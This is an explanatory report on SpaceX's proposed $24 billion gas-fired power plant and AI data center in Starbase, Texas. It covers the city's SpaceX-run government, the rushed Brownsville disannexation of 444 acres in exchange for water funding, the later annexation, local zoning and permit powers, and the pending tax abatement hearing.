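# SpaceX's AI data center and gas plant in Starbase, Texas: approving a project in a company-run city

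## Starbase, its government and the proposed project

Starbase is a small city at the southern tip of Texas, close to Boca Chica Beach and the Mexican border. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has its headquarters there and builds, tests and launches its Starship rockets in the area. In November 2026 the city gave notice that SpaceX wants to build a gas-fired power plant and an AI data center on about 444 acres inside the city limits, with $24 billion of investment in the first phases. SpaceX has asked the city for a property tax break on the project. The city commission will hear the request on December 9. Two of its three members work for SpaceX.

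Starbase is a company town, where one employer owns most of the property and employs most of the residents. Most of its elected officials also work for that employer, SpaceX. But Starbase is also a legal city that can levy taxes, zone land and issue building permits, which makes the data center an unusual case in local government. Elsewhere, a company with a project of this size has to persuade a city or county whose officials mostly work for other employers. SpaceX still cannot get everything it needs from Starbase. A state agency decides on air pollution, Cameron County sets its own taxes, and until this year the land was in the neighboring city of Brownsville.

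### How Starbase became a city

Before 2025, the launch site and the houses near it stood on unincorporated land, which is part of a county but not of any city. In 2021, SpaceX told the Cameron County Commissioners Court, the five-member elected body that governs the county, that Musk was interested in incorporating the area as a city. County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who heads the court, replied that SpaceX and Musk would have to follow the state's incorporation statutes, according to Ballotpedia's *Starbase, Texas*.

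Those statutes required a local vote, and to call one, supporters needed signatures from at least 10 percent of the proposed city's qualified voters. They filed 70 signatures on December 11, 2024. The county's elections administrator put the number of registered voters at about 154, so 16 signatures would have been enough.

On May 3, 2025, residents voted 212 to 6 to incorporate, according to county elections department figures cited in Space Insider's *SpaceX’s Starbase is Officially a City in Texas*. IFLScience's *Starbase City* gives 216 votes in favor, but the county's own figure is better. Henderson (2025), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Town Becomes Starbase, Elects Bobby Peden as Mayor*, put the number of eligible voters at nearly 300, which would make turnout roughly three quarters. If this count and the earlier one cover the same area, the electorate would have almost doubled in five months.

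Henderson noted that most residents either worked for SpaceX or lived on land it owned, and the Associated Press found that nearly all the voters had some tie to the company. A 97 percent majority is about what one would expect from these voters. The result doesn't measure opinion in Brownsville or the rest of the county, where people could not vote on the matter and some were already worried about losing access to the beach.

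Starbase legally became a city on May 20, 2025, as a Type C municipality, a category in Texas law for places with fewer than 5,000 people. A mayor and two commissioners run a Type C city, and they can levy a property tax of up to 1.5 percent. The city has only the powers that state statutes give it, whereas larger Texas cities can adopt their own charters and have more room to make rules. But a company that wants to build may well find a city with modest powers and sympathetic officials more convenient.

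### The city commission

Mayor Robert "Bobby" Peden joined SpaceX in 2013 as a ground support equipment engineer at its rocket development site in McGregor, Texas, moved to Starbase in December 2023, and is now the company's Vice President of Texas Test and Launch, according to the City of Starbase's *City Commission* page. Commissioner Jordan Buss, SpaceX's Senior Director of Environmental, Health, and Safety, joined the company in 2023 after a career in the energy sector.

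Lois Wallace, the other commissioner, does not work for SpaceX. She runs clinical trials remotely for a pharmaceutical company and has lived in Starbase with her husband since January 2022. Voters originally elected Jenna Petrzelka to the seat in May 2025. She was a former SpaceX engineering manager whose husband was reportedly a vice president of the company, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX employees vote to create city of Starbase* (2025). Petrzelka resigned, and the commission appointed Wallace on January 8, 2026, to serve out the term, according to Hoodline's *Starbase City Hall Shakeup as SpaceX Town Burns Through Leaders Early* (2026).

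None of these seats has yet been contested in an election. Peden, Buss and Petrzelka ran unopposed in 2025. No challenger filed against Peden, Buss or Wallace for the May 2026 election, and the commission moved to cancel the vote, which Texas law allows when every race has a single candidate. Texas Scorecard reported the plan in *SpaceX City to Cancel Election After No Challengers Emerge*.

The first candidates also did not campaign in any way that left a record of their views. Texas Tribune reporters contacted each of them several times before the 2025 election and got no interviews. *Everything we know about the 3 people who want to run Starbase* (2025) concluded that "the entire purpose of the city is to help SpaceX grow." That is the reporters' judgment and appears in no city charter or ordinance, though little in the city's first eighteen months contradicts it.

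### Money and staff

In its first week, the city commission approved a request to borrow $1.55 million from SpaceX at zero interest, about four fifths of the city's preliminary budget of $1.94 million. The loan was a tax revenue anticipation note, a short-term debt that a city repays once its taxes come in. Because the city sold the note privately to SpaceX and would repay it within a year, it did not have to use the municipal bond market or get the Texas Attorney General's approval (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The city then had an estimated 500 residents, most of them SpaceX employees.

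SpaceX lends the city money, the city spends it on services for SpaceX and its staff, and the city repays the loan from property taxes that SpaceX helps to pay. Speaking to The Texas Tribune, Leonardo Olivares, a former manager of several South Texas cities, compared the arrangement to a shell game but added, "It's not wrong. Everything's legit."

The city has since moved toward funding itself with taxes and fees. Officials proposed a $5.3 million budget for the 2026 fiscal year, with more than $4 million from property tax and the rest from building permit fees, according to KRGV's *$5.3 million budget proposed for city of Starbase* (2025). Property taxes would not arrive until January 2026, so the commission also began the process for a second note from SpaceX, for over $1 million, to cover the last months of 2025. The tax rate was 55 cents per $100 of value, which yields about $4.3 million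 on a tax base of $778 million. In August 2026 the commission discussed raising the rate by about 25 cents, the most it could adopt without voter approval, according to *Starbase Set To Increase Property Taxes By 46%*, by jsalinas of the radio station KURV.

SpaceX has estimated that the data center's taxable value in its first year would be $13.8 billion (Marigny, 2026, *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*), almost eighteen times the value of all taxable property in the city in August 2025. The commission's decision about taxing the project will affect the city's finances far more than anything it has decided so far.

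The city has a small staff. The city administrator, Cayetana Polanco, co-founded a biometric identity company before joining the city. She was previously the assistant to Kent Myers, a forty-year veteran of municipal government whom the first commission hired to set up the city. She works with a city clerk, who also serves the municipal court, and a data and project manager. Max Levin, formerly of the federal Millennium Challenge Corporation, directs the city's economic development corporation, a body that Texas cities can create to fund local development. All four live in Starbase.

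By February 2026, the city had a volunteer fire department and plans for a police force. Its administrator had proposed a municipal court with a part-time judge. O'Kane (2026) reported in *SpaceX’s Starbase city is getting its own court* that the mayor would serve as judge until the city appointed one. Starbase also handles its own building permits and inspections, which is directly relevant to the data center.

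### The hearing notice

City officials posted the notice on Friday, November 6, 2026. It describes a project in which SpaceX would "construct, own, and operate a gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility" on about 444 acres within the city limits. The company expects to invest around $24 billion in the initial phases, and the project may expand later. The site is in the Cameron County Enterprise Zone, an area designated for development incentives, so it can be considered for a property tax abatement.

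The commission is to consider two agreements with SpaceX. One is a tax abatement under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, which would exempt property from part or all of the city's property tax for a set time. The other falls under Chapter 380 of the Local Government Code, which lets a city give grants, loans or other aid for economic development. The public may attend the hearing and speak.

The notice gives few details for a project of this size. Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*, found that it stated neither the value nor the duration of the proposed tax break. The press coverage also cites no figure from the notice for computing capacity or the power plant's output. A resident relying only on the notice to speak on December 9 would know roughly how much SpaceX plans to spend, but could not work out what the city might give up in return.

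Papers that SpaceX had to submit elsewhere fill some of the gaps. In September it registered with the state for an air permit for gas turbines with a combined output of roughly 750 megawatts. The filing doesn't mention a data center, but it lists the federal industry code for computer processing and data preparation, as The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) pointed out three days before the city posted its notice. According to the county commissioners' agenda papers, quoted by Mosbrucker-Garza (2026) in *SpaceX’s old tax breaks in Cameron County expired last year*, the data center would use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, and would run on power from its own plant to limit the load on the public grid.

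The air permit filing also shows that the site lies along Boca Chica Boulevard near the Port of Brownsville, roughly 13 miles west of the Starship launch pad. The data center would legally be in Starbase, though on a map it would appear to be on the edge of Brownsville.

### Why a rocket company is building AI computing

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. The two companies linked the merger to plans to launch data centers into orbit on SpaceX's rockets. SpaceX's current data centers are on the ground, however. The acquisition gave it Colossus, a group of AI data centers in the Memphis area, where xAI had used temporary gas turbines to get computing running quickly. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to other AI companies, so a new data center can earn money from outside customers as well as serve xAI's models. Before the notice of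 the Starbase project appeared, SpaceX had been advertising there for data center and power plant staff, including an engineer with experience of connecting generators to a data center on the same site.

### The 10-gigawatt figure

*Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026) reported that Musk told SpaceX investors in October 2026 that the company planned to build at least 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2027. This target is for the company as a whole, but some reports mistakenly give it as the size of the Starbase data center. For example, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* includes the phrase "massive 10 gigawatt site."

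The power plant gives a better idea of the size of the first phases. At roughly 750 megawatts (0.75 gigawatts), it could supply about one thirteenth of the company-wide target of 10 gigawatts, and somewhat less after subtracting cooling and reserve capacity. A site that made 10 gigawatts from its own gas would need generators equal to nearly an eighth of the capacity of all the gas plants now operating in Texas, which *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) puts at about 84 gigawatts. SpaceX may expand at Starbase, since the notice allows for it, but the coverage of the notice includes no figure for how much.

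### The approvals and where they stand

The project depends on decisions by several governments. The list below gives the status of each decision as of December 6, 2026. It includes two tax breaks that would lower the project's cost, though SpaceX could legally build without them. It omits the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main power grid, because the data center would at first run on its own power.

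1. A site inside Starbase. Brownsville had to release the land first, and did so earlier in 2026 at SpaceX's request, according to Ardary (2026), in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center*. This step is complete.
2. Building permits and inspections. The City of Starbase is responsible for these. Press reports in November dealt with air and taxes and left the status of any building permits unclear. Thomas found from satellite images that SpaceX had begun installing turbines before it had its air permit.
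3. An air permit for the power plant. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), a state agency, issued it in the week of November 16. The agency had just resumed work on data center permits after a pause that Governor Greg Abbott ordered, as Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, reported.
4. A county tax abatement. The Cameron County Commissioners Court voted 3-2 on November 17 against taking the request further. Commissioner Joey Lopez, who was on the losing side, called it "dead," according to Edwards (2026), in *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*.
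5. A city tax abatement and the related Chapter 380 agreement. The Starbase city commission decides on both. The hearing is on December 9, and the request is still pending.

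## Moving the site from Brownsville into Starbase

Until August 29, 2026, the 444 acres were part of Brownsville, a city of nearly 200,000 people. Brownsville could zone the land, tax it and require permits for anything built there. SpaceX asked the Brownsville City Commission to release the land and offered up to $220 million for the region's water supply in return. The commission agreed about ten days later. The land was part of Starbase by November 6, when Starbase posted its hearing notice.

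### The site

The most exact location for the site comes from the air permit registration that SpaceX's consultants filed with the state on September 8. The 956 Report published the registration's coordinates, 25.957265 degrees north and 97.369633 degrees west, which fall on a parcel north of State Highway 4 (also called Boca Chica Boulevard). The site is roughly 13 miles west of the Starship launch pad, which is at about 97.16 degrees west. The tract runs from the highway to the Port of Brownsville, near the oil storage tanks on the ship channel. Brownsville's landfill is just to the west.

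Nobody lived on the land. Brownsville had zoned it for heavy industry and farming, and its total value was $3,968, according to KRGV's *Brownsville commissioners approve 444 acre disannexation and SpaceX water agreement* (2026). Mayor John Cowen Jr. said in KRGV's *'I did not feel comfortable'* (2026) that it brought the city about $200 to $250 a year in property tax. These figures are inconsistent, since $200 on $3,968 would be a tax rate of 5 percent, far above what Texas cities charge. On either figure, the land added almost nothing to the city's budget.

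Reports differ on who owned the land. The radio report *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX*, by jsalinas, described it as a recent SpaceX acquisition, while city officials said that 48 families or trust members owned it. The podcast episode *444 acres, $220 million, one meeting*, published by Newlin (2026), offers a likely explanation. SpaceX was under contract to buy about 1,300 acres in the area from roughly 28 landowners, so it may have agreed to buy the land but not yet completed the purchase.

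### Ten days in August

Cowen said on August 29 that the city had received the proposal about a week and a half earlier, or around August 19. On August 21 the commission held a special meeting with a public hearing and voted unanimously for the disannexation on first reading, according to Govly's *City Commission Special Meeting 08/21/26* (2026). SpaceX was already discussing investment in the region's water plants, but the two sides had not agreed on an amount.

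The ordinance needed a second reading. On the evening of August 28, the boards of the Brownsville Public Utilities Board and the Southmost Regional Water Authority approved their parts of the water agreement. The city commission met at 4 p.m. the next day, a Saturday, and by 10 p.m. had unanimously approved both the agreement and the disannexation.

Sheila McCorkle, SpaceX's vice president for Starship legal and regulatory issues, told commissioners that the company would withdraw its offer if they did not accept it that day, The Texas Tribune reported. She also said that SpaceX would not accept the water agreement without the disannexation, so the commission had to approve both or lose the money. Commissioners asked for 72 hours to deliberate, and she refused. When Commissioner Tino Villarreal asked her, "What's the rush?" she replied that the company liked to do things as quickly as possible,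 according to FOX 26's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation* (2026).

Thirty members of the public spoke. Some supported SpaceX and pointed to the money it had brought to Brownsville. Leaders of Starbase's economic development corporation also spoke in favor. Becca Hinojosa of the South Texas Environmental Justice Network said the city was rushing the item through to benefit SpaceX at the expense of low-income residents and had told the public too little. Uriel Gavito, an independent journalist who lives in Brownsville, asked what SpaceX would do with the land and why it needed the land to be outside the city's jurisdiction.

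The commissioners received the annexation plan 90 minutes after public comment had closed, according to the San Antonio Current, and only then shared its details with the audience. Some residents kept speaking after the comment period ended, and police escorted several people out.

### What SpaceX said about its plans

McCorkle said SpaceX made the request because it wanted to use the port and the shipping channel. He also said Brownsville provided no utilities or other services to the land, and Starbase could supply them sooner and at lower cost. SpaceX did not say what it would build, but it ruled out using the area for rocket launches or testing, as Cerca News' *Brownsville Advances Proposal to Disannex 444 Acres in Cameron County* (2026) reported after the first reading.

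Mayor Cowen, who had to guess at SpaceX's plans, told The Texas Tribune two days after the vote that he believed the company would build Starship rockets at Starbase and move them across the property to barges bound for Louisiana.

Signs of a different plan had already appeared. In July, eWeek's *SpaceX Plans New Texas AI Data Center, Report Says* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that SpaceX was considering several places in Texas for a data center on the scale of its Memphis sites. After the August 29 meeting, activists found SpaceX job advertisements, including one for a lawyer to work on land acquisition, on-site power generation and gas pipelines for a data center in Brownsville.

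Ten days after the vote, SpaceX's consultants filed the air permit registration, which lists 35 turbines by make and model. They are unlikely to have prepared it from scratch in that time, so SpaceX very probably had the power plant in mind when McCorkle addressed the commission. Her reported remarks did not rule out a power plant, but Brownsville's mayor was picturing a route for rockets when the city gave up its authority over the land.

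### What Brownsville received

The water money was a term of the transfer, although reporter Kristen Mosbrucker-Garza called it a donation in the podcast. SpaceX agreed to put $40 million into escrow within 30 days and then make six quarterly payments of $30 million once the larger of two water projects could go ahead. The city can spend the money only on qualifying water and wastewater projects, and the money is released from escrow as those projects reach milestones. SpaceX gets no water capacity, ownership share or credit toward future bills in return, according to the city's statement in Water Online's *COB Approves Water Infrastructure MOU To Support Long-Term Community Growth, 444-Acre Disannexation*.

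One project would treat wastewater for reuse as drinking water, adding 8 million gallons a day for $40 million. The city had secured $12.7 million of that in state grants. The other project would expand a desalination plant that treats brackish groundwater, adding about 10 million gallons a day for about $202 million. Together, the grants and SpaceX's full contribution would cover all but about $9 million of the combined cost.

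Brownsville uses about 21 million gallons of water a day, 70 percent of it from the Rio Grande, so another 18 million gallons would be a very large gain. Commissioner Gustavo De Leon said the city had to find money for water wherever it could. Cowen said the projects could reduce or even end the city's dependence on the river, and that the city would not have to borrow or compete for grants to build them.

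Critics objected mainly to how the two sides had bargained. The San Antonio Current repeated the local news site myRGV's phrase "lopsided power dynamics" to describe the relationship between the city and the company. Matthew Rosas, a resident, told KRGV that the deadline sounded "more like a threat." Cowen conceded much of this, calling the deal rushed and "take it or leave it," and said he had asked SpaceX to wait at least until Tuesday.

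The shortage of information was arguably more damaging than the shortage of time. At the $13.8 billion valuation that SpaceX later gave Cameron County, a city taxing the project's full value at Starbase's 2025 rate would collect about $76 million in the first year. Three years at that level would exceed the whole $220 million.

Brownsville might never have collected such sums, because SpaceX could have built elsewhere or negotiated a tax break, and computing equipment loses value quickly. But commissioners who thought they were giving up $250 a year could not take the possible revenue into account.

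### Whether the land could have left anyway

Cowen's main defense was that a "no" vote would have cost Brownsville the money without keeping the land. He said the owners could have won the disannexation in court. Activists who attended the meeting said McCorkle had made the same point.

Texas law partly supports this argument. A large city with its own charter, such as Brownsville, can release land under its charter rules, but landowners can also start the process. Section 43.141 of the Local Government Code allows petitions to leave a city that has failed to provide services, and petitioners can sue if the city refuses. McCorkle emphasized the lack of services, which suggests that SpaceX had this law in mind, though coverage of the meeting does not name a statute.

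Austin has released land under the same section, in some cases after individual property owners petitioned for it. In April 2026, its council held a hearing on a 0.219-acre parcel under Senate Bill 1844, a 2025 disannexation law, and approved the request 10-0, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks the council.

Brownsville's ordinance removed the land from both the city limits and the city's extraterritorial jurisdiction, or ETJ. A Texas city's ETJ is a belt of land outside its limits where it keeps some control over development and where other cities generally cannot annex without its consent. An Austin ordinance, by contrast, released a property from the city limits but kept it in Austin's ETJ. If Brownsville had done the same, Starbase could not have annexed the site without Brownsville's consent.

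A 2023 state law lets owners petition separately to leave an ETJ, so Cowen may have been right about where the land would eventually end up. But two petitions and a lawsuit could have taken many months, and SpaceX would not wait three days. McCorkle also told commissioners that if they refused, the company would "look at other opportunities at our other facilities," which seems inconsistent with a plan to sue for this site. The company's hurry gave Brownsville more bargaining power than Cowen accounted for.

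### Annexation by Starbase

Starbase then had to annex the land. Most annexations in Texas now need some form of local consent, which a city can obtain in three ways, as Zech (2022) set out:

- Every owner of the land asks for annexation.
- Where fewer than 200 people live in the area, its voters sign a petition. In some cases landowners must sign as well.
- Where 200 or more people live in the area, its voters approve annexation in an election. In some cases landowners must also sign a petition.

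Annexation at the owners' request is the simplest procedure. The city agrees in writing with the owners on the services it will provide, gives public notice and holds one hearing. Its governing body can adopt the annexation ordinance at that hearing. This was the natural choice for vacant land that SpaceX owned or was buying, though it is not clear from press reports which procedure Starbase used.

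The land also has to be close to the annexing city. A Texas city can generally annex land only within its own ETJ, which begins at the city limits. For a city of fewer than 5,000 people, the ETJ normally extends half a mile. In 2025 Starbase covered only about 1,000 acres near the coast, far from the site, which is 13 miles west of the launch pad.

A much larger annexation may have closed the gap. In February 2026, Starbase began annexing about 7,100 acres. More than half of that land was federal, including parts of a national wildlife refuge, and another 1,000 acres belonged to the state parks department, KURV reported. City officials said the annexation would clarify who was responsible in an emergency such as a large fire. It would also create "clear, cohesive city boundaries," according to the city's *c-4 Annexation* page. Starbase completed the annexation on September 21, bringing the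 city to about 8,100 acres, according to *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026).

The 7,133-acre annexation probably did not include the 444-acre site. The plan already covered about 7,100 acres in February, when the site was still in Brownsville, and the original 1,000 acres plus the 7,133 account for the whole of the new total. Starbase therefore seems to have annexed the site separately between August 29 and November 6, most likely after September 21. Mosbrucker-Garza confirmed on November 11 that the project was on the same 444 acres that Brownsville had released.

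The city's page says that owners "voluntarily request or agree" to join under the procedure used for the larger annexation, but Mosbrucker-Garza reported that the annexation was not voluntary. Mosbrucker-Garza also reported that the land had 280 owners and that at least 12 landowners had signed in support. More than half of the area's registered voters must sign a petition under this procedure. If those voters own half of the land or less, more than half of the landowners must sign too. The city can therefore annex land whose owners didn't sign. If only 12 owners signed, that would be far short of half.

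The 444 acres moved from Brownsville to Starbase in ten weeks at most. By comparison, the City of Gatesville, in central Texas, tells property owners that a voluntary annexation typically takes four to six months and involves three public meetings. That estimate covers only joining a city, not leaving another one.

State annexation law gave residents no way to force a vote on the site. It requires an election only when a city annexes an area with at least 200 inhabitants, and only those inhabitants can vote. The site had no inhabitants, and although people in Brownsville could speak at the two August meetings, the law did not give them a vote on land leaving their city. Some city charters let voters petition for a referendum on an ordinance after it has passed, but opponents do not appear to have tried this.

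### Brownsville's data center moratorium

Brownsville was considering limits on data centers when SpaceX made its request. On July 16, residents received a letter from the city about an unnamed company's plan to build one inside the city. Opponents filled city hall and demanded a moratorium, and the company withdrew its application, according to Gavito. The city commission then planned a workshop on a 90-day moratorium for September 1, three days after the Saturday meeting.

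Activists said the timing was no coincidence. SpaceX refused to wait the 72 hours that commissioners asked for, which would have lasted until the day of the workshop. This gives the activists' claim some support, but the workshop was only a discussion, and commissioners would still have needed to adopt a moratorium afterwards. SpaceX also had stronger reasons to leave Brownsville than avoiding a 90-day halt, because the transfer permanently removed the land from the city's zoning, permits and taxes.

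The November coverage described SpaceX as having avoided the moratorium. Garcia's Texas Tribune article, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (2026), also carried a headline ending in "sidestepping moratorium." KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026) used the same headline and said the project was "bypassing a local data center moratorium."

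These descriptions are misleading about the order of events. Brownsville had no moratorium in force on August 29, and its commission had not yet held the workshop. The November reports imply that the city adopted a moratorium later, though the date is unclear. Any later moratorium could not have covered the 444 acres, because they were no longer in the city or its ETJ. More accurately, SpaceX got the land out of Brownsville's jurisdiction before the city could impose a moratorium. Governor Abbott's separate pause on state permits did not depend on which city the site was in.

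A 90-day moratorium would probably have delayed the project without stopping it. If the commission had adopted one on September 1, the earliest possible date, it would have expired on November 30 unless the city extended it.

The permanent rules under discussion were a far bigger obstacle. According to a city notice quoted in the San Antonio Current, they could have required special permits, closed-loop cooling and landscaping to reduce noise. SpaceX already planned to use closed-loop cooling. But the rules could also have kept data centers at least a mile from homes, schools, hospitals, places of worship and one another, and limited each to five acres. SpaceX's site is almost ninety times that size, so the company would have needed Brownsville to relax the limit or grant an exception.

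## Permission to build: what a Texas city or county can require

The annexation gave Starbase the power to approve or refuse construction on the 444 acres. SpaceX needs the city's approval to build, which is separate from the state's air permit and any tax break. The December 9 hearing is only about taxes and incentives, so the commission will not vote on whether SpaceX may build the data center.

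### The powers that come with city limits

Zoning is the broadest of a city's powers over construction. The city divides its land into districts and lists the uses that each one allows. An owner can start some uses "by right," without approval of the use itself. Others need a special-use permit, which the city's governing body can refuse or grant with conditions. Before adopting or changing its zoning, a city must hold a public hearing and publish notice of it more than two weeks ahead. Texas's zoning statute also requires a city without its own charter, such as Starbase, to notify nearby owners individually if it has no zoning commission.

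Subdivision rules apply when an owner divides a tract. The owner files a plat, which is a map of the proposed lots, streets and utility lines, and the city checks it against its standards. The city must approve a plat that meets the rules, so it has little discretion at this stage.

Building and fire codes govern the construction itself. Inside Texas cities, state law makes a version of the International Building Code the default for commercial buildings, and each city can amend it. Jaspector's *State Building Permits*, a commercial guide, describes Texas as having no mandatory statewide building code, which is roughly right only for rural land. Inspectors check foundations, wiring and fire protection as work proceeds. If they find a serious violation or unpermitted work, the city can issue a stop-work order. Cities can also limit noise through a separate ordinance or their nuisance rules.

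A city's approval doesn't replace permits from other governments. SpaceX still has to follow federal and state rules on land, air, water and wildlife, as Planning Magazine's *SpaceX Gets a Crash Course in Launching a Company Town* pointed out.

### Starbase's zoning code

The commission adopted city codes at its first two meetings in May 2025 and was already working on a zoning ordinance, The Texas Tribune reported. It passed the ordinance unanimously on June 23, five weeks after Starbase became a city.

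The ordinance has three types of district: mixed use, open space and heavy industrial. Most parcels are in the mixed-use district. The heavy industrial areas on the city's map are SpaceX's sites, according to Planning Magazine.

*SpaceX's New Company Town Considers Adopting NIMBY Zoning Code* (Britschgi, 2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reviews Starbase's 52-page draft zoning code. The heavy industrial district would allow industrial uses, along with offices and shops that serve them. In the mixed-use district, owners could build houses, duplexes and townhomes by right, but they would need a special-use permit for a hotel, a liquor store or a building with three or more homes.

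Before granting such a permit, the city commission would have to hold a public hearing and find that the project was compatible with its surroundings and served the public interest, and that the owner had dealt with its effects. The commission could also set conditions on density, parking, landscaping and appearance. Britschgi, who objects to most zoning, was mainly worried about housing, but his account also suggests that a three-unit apartment building in Starbase could face a stricter review than a factory on industrial land. This comparison is based on the draft, and the commission may have changed the details before adopting it.

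Landowners were alarmed by a city notice warning that they might "lose the right to continue" using their property, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX company town is reportedly notifying residents*. A 2023 state law requires all Texas cities to use that wording in such notices, so it isn't evidence of a threat from SpaceX's new city. Texas law also generally protects uses that were legal before the zoning took effect. The owners had better reason to worry about what they could build later and what SpaceX might build next to them.

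At the June meeting, City Attorney Andy Messer told a crowd of worried property owners that the city was not planning to use eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use. Rose Applegate, whose family has a home in the area, said of tanks going up along the property line, "What are those tanks? We don't know," according to KRGV's *New zoning ordinance sparks property concerns in city of Starbase* (2025). The mayor and city administrator declined to answer the station's questions on camera.

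### Zoning and permits for the 444 acres

No published record shows how Starbase has zoned the data center site. The 2025 map could not have covered it, since the land was then in Brownsville. The City of Starbase's annexation page lists parcels and hearing notices but no zoning for this site, and the press coverage doesn't mention any.

Heavy industrial zoning is the most likely choice, since it would match how the city treated SpaceX's other sites and how Brownsville had zoned most of this land. Under that zoning, if Starbase kept the draft's terms, SpaceX could probably build the data center and power plant without a special-use permit or a public hearing on the use. Under either of the other two classifications, it would probably need a rezoning or a special-use permit, both of which require a hearing.

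No city permit for the project has turned up either. The City of Starbase's *Commission Updates* page links to an online permit portal and to application checklists for commercial construction and site development, so the city has a process for such a project. News reports seldom cover routine building permits, so the lack of coverage is weak evidence that SpaceX doesn't have one.

It is also unclear who would review the plans. Starbase's staff page lists no planner, building official or inspector. Small cities often hire private firms for this work, and Starbase may do the same. Reviewing a $24 billion data center with its own gas plant would be demanding even for a large city's building department.

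### Work that has already begun

SpaceX says the project has already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. That would be about five times the population of Starbase, which Planning Magazine put at 600. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) gives a separate figure for SpaceX's TeraFab project in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, where the first phase should create 3,000 jobs.

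SpaceX has not explained what the 3,000 jobs at Starbase are, and some may be off-site. But satellite images show that work on the land had started by November, with turbines being installed before the state issued the air permit.

Which local permits SpaceX needed depends partly on when the work started. If there was a gap between Brownsville's release of the land on August 29 and Starbase's annexation, the site was briefly unincorporated, and SpaceX could have cleared land and poured foundations during that time without a city building permit. Texas law also generally lets an owner continue a use that was lawful when the annexation began. After the annexation, new buildings would have needed Starbase's approval. We cannot tell whether SpaceX had all the local permits it needed without dates for the annexation and each stage of construction.

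### The same project in an ordinary city or on county land

In an ordinary Texas city, the land's zoning would matter most. A company with land already zoned for heavy industry might need only a plat, a site plan and building permits, and city staff could approve much of that without a council vote. Brownsville's existing zoning may therefore not have been much of an obstacle to SpaceX, unlike the city's proposed data center rules.

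A rezoning usually goes through two public hearings, one before a planning and zoning commission and one before the city council. Under state law, if the owners of at least 20 percent of the land within 200 feet object, the rezoning generally needs three quarters of the governing body's votes. In Starbase this would mean all three members, so Lois Wallace, the only commissioner who doesn't work for SpaceX, could block it.

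A project on unincorporated land would usually not need a zoning decision, because the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code* gives counties zoning power only in certain places. One is Padre Island, a barrier island partly in Cameron County, which the Legislature singled out because people visit it for recreation. Cameron County can therefore zone land on the island but not an industrial tract beside the port.

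Counties do review subdivisions, septic systems and building in floodplains, and larger counties can adopt a fire code for commercial buildings. The table compares the main local rules in the three settings.

| | Ordinary Texas city | Starbase | Unincorporated land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Yes, in most cities | Yes, with three types of district | None, apart from a few areas named in state law |
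| Commercial building code | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Fire code | Yes | Yes, though the adopted terms are unclear | Optional for larger counties, including Cameron |
| Noise | City ordinance | Possibly under a nuisance ordinance | Mainly the state's disorderly conduct law |
| Building moratorium | Possible, within state limits | Possible, within state limits | No clear power in state law |
| City property tax | Yes | Yes, unless the city grants an abatement | None |

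Noise from a gas plant that runs day and night is likely to matter to its neighbors. Under the state's disorderly conduct law, noise is presumed unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an official has warned whoever is making it. A city can set a much lower limit and enforce it at the property line. Starbase was working on a nuisance ordinance in 2025, but it is unclear from the coverage whether the ordinance limits industrial noise. A strict limit would be awkward for the city because SpaceX launches rockets there.

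The Texas Tribune counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas and found that nearly half were on unincorporated land, outside any city. Some developers probably chose those sites for cheap land, gas pipelines or power lines, so the count doesn't measure how many were avoiding city rules. But it does show that a company doesn't need its own city to build a data center without zoning.

### What a friendly city adds

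Once Brownsville had released the land, SpaceX could have left it unincorporated, and no city could have zoned it, required a building permit or taxed it. Joining Starbase made the site subject to a building code, a zoning ordinance and a city property tax, so on paper SpaceX now faces more local regulation than it would have outside the city.

The advantage for SpaceX is that officials close to the company write and apply those rules. When residents voted to create the city, The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025) raised the possibility that the city would adopt more lenient rules than the county's. Its zoning could hardly be more lenient, since the county has almost none. The city is more useful to SpaceX when the company needs a government to act. Two commission votes are normally enough to change an ordinance, although state conflict-of-interest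 law may require some members to abstain.

The county commissioners court controls local roads on unincorporated land, but Starbase controls its own streets. KRGV reported that the city commission approved requests to block access to several of them at the June 2025 meeting where it adopted the zoning. Boca Chica Boulevard is a state highway, so the city has less control over it. For roads within the data center site, though, SpaceX can deal with Starbase alone.

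Being in Starbase also protects the site from annexation by another city, including Brownsville. This protection mattered more when Texas cities could annex many areas without the owners' agreement. Current rules require the owner's consent, so Brownsville would have struggled to take back vacant land that SpaceX owned even without this protection. It still has some value to a company planning to invest $24 billion, because the Legislature could change the rules again.

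Starbase can also offer incentives. A city tax abatement can only excuse SpaceX from a tax that it would not owe on unincorporated land, so even a full abatement would leave the company no better off than without the annexation. Grants or loans under a Chapter 380 agreement could go further. Cameron County can offer its own incentives whether or not the site is in the city, and it has refused SpaceX's request.

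The strongest reason for SpaceX to want the site in Starbase is probably predictability. County land has few rules, but SpaceX would need roads, floodplain permits and other services from a commissioners court it does not control. In Starbase, it deals with a city whose mayor is a SpaceX vice president. State law can make that advantage last, because most changes to local rules do not apply to a project once its developer has filed the first permit application. If SpaceX has filed, a future city commission that opposed the data center would find it hard to block it through zoning.

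### State limits on every Texas city

Texas law limits a city's power to refuse or delay construction. A city normally has 30 days to act on a plat and 45 days to act on a building permit application. It can ask for corrections or reject an application that breaks its rules, but it cannot legally stop a project by failing to act on the application.

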